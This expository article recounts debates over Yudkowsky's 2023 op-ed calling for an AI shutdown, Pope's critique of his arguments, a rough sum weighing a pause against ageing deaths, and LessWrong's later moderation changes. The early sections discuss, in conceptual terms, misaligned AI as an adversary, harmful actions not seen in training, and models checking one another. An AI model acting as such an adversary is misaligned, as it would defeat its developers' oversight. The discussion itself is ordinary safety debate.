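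Commenters found two gaps in this argument. One was that developers control each reward only while they control the training data. If an AI keeps learning after deployment, they have chosen only the mechanism that gives out rewards, as evolution did. One user suggested a fix in which the deployed system doesn't learn on its own. Developers would record the events it failed to predict, add them to a simulator and retrain it in batches. The other gap was that an AI might find a harmful action that never came up in training, so developers would have had no chance to withhold the reward. Pope seems right that ice cream doesn't demonstrate this second failure. But he listed the failure himself among the ways bad behaviour could arise, and removing Yudkowsky's favourite example doesn't make it unlikely.

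Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's advice that alignment researchers should think like computer security experts, who assume that someone is looking for every flaw. Pope wrote that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because the attackers adapt. He argued that the training process isn't an attacker and won't adapt, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution. A commenter replied that the whole point of artificial intelligence is to create something that thinks, so the product of training may be the adversary.

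In the exchange that followed, both thought that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but that the training process would not be. The commenter thought that most combinations of training goal and data would produce a misaligned AI, so developers needed the security habit when choosing them. The 99% figure also looks less comforting if Yudkowsky is right that the first failure kills everyone. Pope answered that developers could get close to 100% by, for example, training several models and having them check one another.

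Yudkowsky first replied that the post was "kinda long" and asked Pope for his strongest point. Several users found this rude, while others said that Yudkowsky had already debated many critics at length. Pope chose his objection to Yudkowsky's remark in the interview that current AI doesn't get smarter as you run it. He had taken this to mean that models don't become better learners during training, and had cited research showing that they do. Yudkowsky said Pope had completely misunderstood him, since he meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it.

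Pope also replied to this version, arguing that developers choose to keep training separate from use. OpenAI could update a model during a conversation, but that would cost more and let users corrupt the model with bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and those systems didn't need much less data than others. Pope therefore doubted that continuous learning alone would suddenly carry AI past human abilities.

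Yudkowsky also complained that Pope had chosen to respond to an unrehearsed interview for a lay audience, and told him to respond to an item from the essay *A List of Lethalities* instead. Pope had already done that seven months earlier, in a post about the essay's item on evolution. That post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as his new one got in a day.

### How the forums received the op-ed

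The Effective Altruism Forum linkpost *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023) has 212 points. The score doesn't measure how many people wanted a shutdown, because people also upvote posts they just want others to see.

In the LessWrong thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, many commenters welcomed Yudkowsky's candour. One liked that he had spelled out how much he was asking for, and suggested a pledge that would take effect only once enough countries and companies had joined. Another thought that people worried about extinction had deceived the world by deliberately keeping the debate from the public, and that the pause letter continued the deception. Someone replied with a list of evidence that leaders had already heard of the debate. For example, Barack Obama had discussed a book on superintelligence with the magazine WIRED in 2016,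 and Musk had warned American state governors in 2017. But the same user agreed that many people worried about AI risk had tried to keep it from becoming a major political issue.

Others thought the op-ed was too certain. A user who worked full-time on AI risk said no existing argument was rigorous enough to support "we are all going to die" without qualification. This user also objected to Yudkowsky's use of an email from his partner about a child losing a first tooth, because he presented their grief as what insiders talk about when his views were at the far end of the range. Another user, who had felt the same grief about their own daughter for two years, defended the passage but expected the op-ed to do more harm than good because so many people disliked Yudkowsky. A third user asked who else was going to write the op-ed.

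### Counting the deaths during a delay

One critic put the risk of ruin at about 1% and feared that strict controls would delay life-extending treatments by years or decades, but offered to support the controls in return for much more funding for longevity research. One user replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. Another, aged 53, would have said "full speed ahead" at 1%, but thought the risk was much higher and was prepared to die without the treatments.

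One user estimated that ageing would kill between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people over 30 years. A person who believed that only advanced AI could prevent these deaths, and who cared mainly about people now alive, would see a 30-year ban as mass manslaughter.

A simple sum shows what the two sides would have to believe. It is an illustration, and it counts only people now alive. Let r be the amount by which a pause cuts the chance of extinction, D the number of deaths during the delay, and q the chance that AI would have prevented them. The pause saves more lives than it costs if

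r × 8 billion > q × D.

With D = 1.9 billion and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 950 million, so r must be more than about 12%. If D is 3.8 billion, r must be more than about 24%. An estimate of 1% for the whole risk is below both thresholds, and someone who holds it would favour the 30-year pause only if q were below about 4%. A six-month pause is much easier to justify. If the 1.9 billion deaths are spread evenly over the 30 years, about 32 million occur in any six months, and r needs to be only about 0.2%.

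The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and the reduction could be small even if the risk is high. The user who counted the deaths also made this point, arguing that engineers learn by building things and watching them fail, so they would learn almost nothing from 30 years without large models. Another user replied that governments could use the time to work out regulation and testing, but neither user had a good historical example of people getting such things right without first learning from failures.

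The sum leaves out future generations, which several commenters considered the main reason to avoid extinction. It also leaves out the extra years everyone would live if a pause only postponed a disaster, and the difference between a death at 90 and a death at 9. Including these three things would strengthen the case for a pause, but the sum also omits any war over enforcement and any other catastrophe that AI might have prevented, which would weaken it.

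### The White House and the 2025 book

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing within a day. In the 30 March transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the pause letter's signatories wanted. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) identifies him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. When Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she mentioned the comprehensive process again. Asked next whether President Biden worried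 that AI could become self-aware, she said that the administration was taking "this very seriously", but she never responded to the prediction itself.

Yudkowsky has not softened his view. In 2025 he and Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the op-ed's central claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offered vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Two of these critics had offered the 2022 bet against rapid AI progress. All three were responding to people who said the critics' work would destroy the world.

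A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the book was better argued than some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing, but made the same complaint about its analogies. The reviewer said the case that an AI would acquire strange goals relied largely on an analogy with human evolution, and that the book mostly failed to address the differences between evolution and AI training that Pope had described in 2023.

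## New users, more AI posts and tighter moderation

Yudkowsky's op-ed also brought new people to LessWrong, some of whom signed up to call its users doomsday cultists. They joined a larger group who had come in the previous few months to talk about AI. In early April the site's moderators announced, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, that they would be stricter, especially with newcomers. They explained that new users now tended to be interested in AI but not particularly committed to the site's way of arguing.

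### How much had changed

The moderators gave few exact figures. One of them wrote in the announcement thread that, according to Google Analytics, traffic had doubled in a year. The archive of LessWrong (2023) lists 50 posts between 03:13 on 28 March and 23:16 on 29 March, or roughly 27 a day. These two days may not be typical, since the pause letter and the op-ed both came out then. The archive also leaves out posts that authors or moderators have since removed.

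Judging by the titles, about 34 of the 50 posts were about AI. AI was at least as common among the posts that readers disliked or ignored, with 13 of the 17 posts that have fewer than 10 points being about it. But about 40 of the 50 highest-scoring posts in LessWrong's archive for March were also about AI, so the moderators couldn't fix the site by removing AI posts without losing most of what readers valued.

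The shift towards AI had begun a year before GPT-4. In 2021 none of the site's main topics made up more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped, while the other topics held steady. A moderator attributed the jump to the new models DALL-E 2 and PaLM, two alarming posts by Yudkowsky, and training programmes that were producing new alignment researchers. Just after GPT-4 came out, a user counted ten AI posts and three on other topics on the front page. Readers could change how the site ranked topics for them, and one reader set it to subtract 200 points from every AI post.

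### Who was arriving

The moderators attributed the influx to AI being in the news, LessWrong doing well in search results, and many other sites linking to it. Some longtime readers were also posting for the first time because the subject now felt urgent.

Ruby, a moderator, also thought the typical newcomer had changed. When LessWrong was more obscure, people tended to find it through related blogs or AI research, so they were more likely to fit in than people who had just read about AI in a newspaper.

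Another moderator was fairly sympathetic to the critics who arrived after the op-ed, and thought it reasonable for people hearing such an extreme claim for the first time to suspect that it was crazy. But so many newcomers had already said this that the moderator thought another post saying it added nothing. The moderator wanted critics to address the actual arguments, and would have been excited to see someone refute individual claims in Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*.

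The moderators were also preparing for an influx of new users. Ruby wrote in April that the questions from beginners weren't overwhelming yet. Team members were debating whether measures of the site's growth would double or increase fivefold by the end of the year. Ruby wanted the defences ready beforehand because the site could suffer a lot of damage while the team was still building them.

### How a newcomer's post got onto the site

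Before April, a moderator had to approve a new user's first post, but first comments appeared immediately. Moderators approved nearly anything a person had written in earnest. If they thought a post was bad, they still approved it but downvoted it, and other users' votes decided how prominent it would be.

This spared the moderators from having to judge every case correctly, but it wasted readers' time. If a post had a score of −20, several people had already opened it, disliked it and voted it down. It could still turn up in search results and lists of recent discussion. If moderators rejected bad submissions themselves, readers would never see them. But the moderators would sometimes reject good ones, and a new user's comment might appear only after the conversation had moved on.

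Ruby sketched a scale of standards that the site could enforce:

- Level 0: spam
- Level 1: anything written by a human
- Level 2: reasonably well written, or at least earnest
- Level 3: not obviously wrong or confused
- Level 4: beyond beginners' questions
- Level 5: new and interesting
- Level 6: the work of aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people
- Level 7: the work of the very top researchers

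The old bar was level 2. Ruby had considered levels from 3 to 5, and in April proposed a bar between 2.5 and 4. The moderators would raise it if many more people came.

Ruby tied the bar to the number of newcomers because moderators will always make mistakes and can only choose which kind to make more often. Suppose that 75% of newcomers' submissions are poor and that 30% of the poor ones slip through. With 20 submissions a day, 4.5 of the 15 poor ones get in, and with 100 a day, 22.5 of the 75 do. If established users write 100 posts and comments a day and the moderators admit every good submission, poor ones rise from about 4% of the total to 15%, even though the moderators' judgment is no worse. To get back to 4.5 a day, the moderators could let through only 6% of the poor submissions, and unless their judgment improved, they would also have to reject more good ones.

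The 75% figure is realistic. A moderator later reported that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day from new users and finding two or three acceptable, so between 75% and 82% failed. The team also rejected a few posts a day. A dozen comments a day is not many, which fits Ruby's admission that much of the work was preparation.

### What the moderators proposed and what they built

The announcement promised two changes within a day or so. Users would need a minimum karma to vote, probably between 1 and 10, and a new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Comment approval was in force within weeks. The voting rule worried people who had read the site for years without writing anything. One of them posted a first comment partly to earn karma. A moderator guessed that the rule would apply only to accounts created since ChatGPT's release, about four months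 earlier.

AI posts faced a higher bar because there were so many of them. A moderator listed common failures. One was to propose an AI that does nothing, which wouldn't stop other people from building AIs that do things. The moderator compared such an AI to a very expensive rock. Another was to give the AI a helpful-sounding instruction in English without explaining how to make it obey. The moderator advised people whose AI posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend four more thinking about one small question they couldn't answer, and write up the result. The moderator was happy to lose people who had confused ideas and wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

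First posts asking for help with depression also got extra scrutiny. The moderator felt bad about this but thought the site didn't have the resources to help everyone who came, and suggested a page of answers for people who were anxious or depressed because of AI.

Ruby at first wanted to reject nearly all beginners' questions about AI, then decided it didn't feel right to shut them out completely. Moderators began sending these questions to regular threads for introductory questions, where established users could answer them if they wished. Ruby also suggested a label for posts on which beginners could comment freely, and gave an example. A reader replied that the example post was far too difficult, and suggested trying it on Ruby's parents or grandparents.

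Users made their own suggestions, including an entrance quiz, a small joining fee and a separate area for beginners. One commenter doubted that a beginners' area would work, because LessWrong had no supply of mentors comparable to the teachers universities pay to mark students' work. Another suggested that a language model could screen new comments, and a moderator had already proposed something similar to the team.

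The public list of rejected submissions took about a month to appear. A moderator's draft answers for rejected users linked to the list before it existed, and a user who followed the link got an error page. The list was working by early May, when the team introduced it in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Anyone could see what the moderators had rejected, usually with a reason, and complain if they disagreed. The standard reasons included ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an introduction that didn't explain the point of the post.

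One user who looked through the list found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, and someone who heard voices at night, and gained respect for the moderators. But many entries, such as long stories about AI, were only mediocre and harder to judge. The moderators disagreed about how to treat fiction from new users.

### Rate limits

Besides approving or rejecting submissions, the moderators could set a rate limit, which caps how often a user may post or comment. In *rate limiting as a mod tool*, the moderator Raemon argued that rate limits gave the team an option between doing nothing and banning someone. For example, a limit of one comment an hour could calm an angry thread, and a stricter limit could give a user who kept causing problems a chance to improve.

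Raemon also wanted new users to be limited by default to one comment a day and one post a week. The first upvote would raise the limit to about three comments a day, and the limit would disappear at 5 or 10 karma. Downvotes would bring it back, eventually cutting a user to one comment a month. The team later settled on a looser starting limit of three comments a day and one post a week.

In April the moderators were still applying limits by hand. If a fairly new user averaged less than 1.5 karma over their last 20 comments, a moderator read some of the comments and decided whether to limit the user to one a day. The system didn't distinguish properly between posts and comments, and at first it restricted people even when they were replying under their own posts.

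One restricted user complained in *lw account restricted ok for me but not sure about lesswrong*. A moderator replied that the team was already spending a couple of person-hours a day on moderation while building the tools for it. After reading the user's posts more closely, the moderator decided the comments were mostly fine and lifted the limit. The moderator regretted that the team had to rely on rough rules when most people deserved a thorough evaluation.

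### What users objected to

A user with ties to academia found the new policy hilarious. The user said LessWrong users resented academics for ignoring people without degrees or publications, but now wanted to turn away people who hadn't read half a million words of the Sequences. The user also argued that newcomers might know other useful things, and that explaining an idea to them could expose its weaknesses. A moderator answered that this works when there are few newcomers compared with existing members, but that a journal can't function if its editors accept everything. Others said they didn't care what academics thought of them.

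The moderator explained why the site needed some filter, but didn't show that the Sequences were the right filter. The moderators partly conceded this, saying that people could learn the same habits elsewhere and that they didn't want to require everyone to read all the essays first.

Another worry was that strict limits would drive away good but unusual contributors. The user Vladimir Nesov proposed testing the planned rule on the early comments of people who had joined in the past three or four years and become clearly good contributors. If the rule would have blocked more than a very few of those comments, Nesov thought the team shouldn't adopt it. Raemon had run a rough version of this test and found that some good users had got downvotes on their first few comments. Raemon expected such people to notice that the site had standards, try to meet them, and lose perhaps a day. Raemon admitted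 that this was a guess, and the past comments couldn't show which of the users slowed down by the rule would have given up.

Limits based on karma also give power to voters. One user pointed out that someone with strong votes could find people whose recent comments had low scores and repeatedly push them under the threshold. Someone replied that other users would probably vote the comments back up, and suggested using the median score so that one heavily downvoted comment couldn't trigger a limit. Another user often found comments with scores between −10 and 10 more interesting than the popular ones, which were more predictable. If so, a rule that limited users with low average scores would discourage some of the site's more original writing. Changing the formula wouldn't solve this problem if the votes themselves favour familiar opinions.

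The angriest complaint came from a user limited to one comment a day, who said this amounted to a ban. The user argued that a new account could escape all restrictions by earning a little karma, while an old account with hundreds of upvoted comments stayed restricted. Raemon apologised for not having explained how to get the limit lifted and said new accounts would soon face the same limit. But Raemon pointed out that the user's last 20 comments averaged 0.9 karma including the user's own votes, so other people had on balance voted them down.

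One newcomer whose first posts had attracted downvotes and criticism said that a clear rejection would have been much better, preferably with some friendly advice. The moderators made the same argument when they opened the public list, saying that a rejected newcomer heard from one moderator instead of being downvoted by a crowd. This seems right for people who want to improve, but rejection doesn't help someone whose good idea a moderator has misunderstood, unless another user finds it on the list and speaks up.

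### What lasted

Later in 2023 the team began to automate the rate limits. The rules in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* used a person's total karma, the score of their last 20 posts and comments excluding their own votes, and their karma from the past month. Counting total karma should make it harder for a few hostile voters to silence an established user, though it does little to protect a newcomer. The Effective Altruism Forum later adopted the same limits, partly because more new users were posting poor AI-generated text there.

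The team also wrote a *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which encourages newcomers to give probabilities. For example, someone who thinks something is extremely unlikely might put the chance at 1% or lower. The guide also says that users admire people who admit mistakes.

In April 2024 the user who had called the limit a ban was among several people under new restrictions, and another long argument followed. Habryka, who runs the site, answered that trying hard didn't entitle anyone to a place on it. He thought he owed established users an explanation, but new ones relatively little. After spending hundreds of hours advising people individually, he had concluded that repeating the advice rarely helped, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He also refused to write exact rules because he thought people would do as much as the rules allowed, so he preferred to let past decisions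 guide later ones. The restricted user called the site a private fiefdom and wanted decisions based on a published model and data.

The moderators had no good data on whether the limits worked. Habryka thought their effect had been fairly small, mostly because the team had set them loosely. Raemon valued the limits because they had made the moderators willing to act. Before, the team had kept a growing list of doubtful users, felt that a ban was too harsh, and eventually approved them.

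The April 2023 thread also included an argument, which went on for years, about a LessWrong feature that lets authors ban particular people from commenting on their posts. Said Achmiz, an established user whom one author had banned, argued that the feature tempts authors to treat fair criticism as bad behaviour. A moderator replied that annoying commenters threatened the site's existence, and that a banned critic could still write a separate post. Achmiz answered that few people would go to that trouble. On 22 August 2025 the site published a post announcing a ban on Achmiz and discussing moderation more broadly.

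By 2026 the moderators also had to deal with AI-written submissions. Under an older guideline, people who wrote with AI help were supposed to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they couldn't verify. The 2026 policy added blocks to mark text from a language model. One moderator wanted the blocks to look more like quotations, so that hurried readers wouldn't take them for the author's own words. The same moderator thought that more than three-quarters of users would be wrong to rely much on AI in their writing, and had seen obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 karma. Voting no longer reliably enforced even level 1 of Ruby's scale, which was just above spam and required a post to be written by a human.
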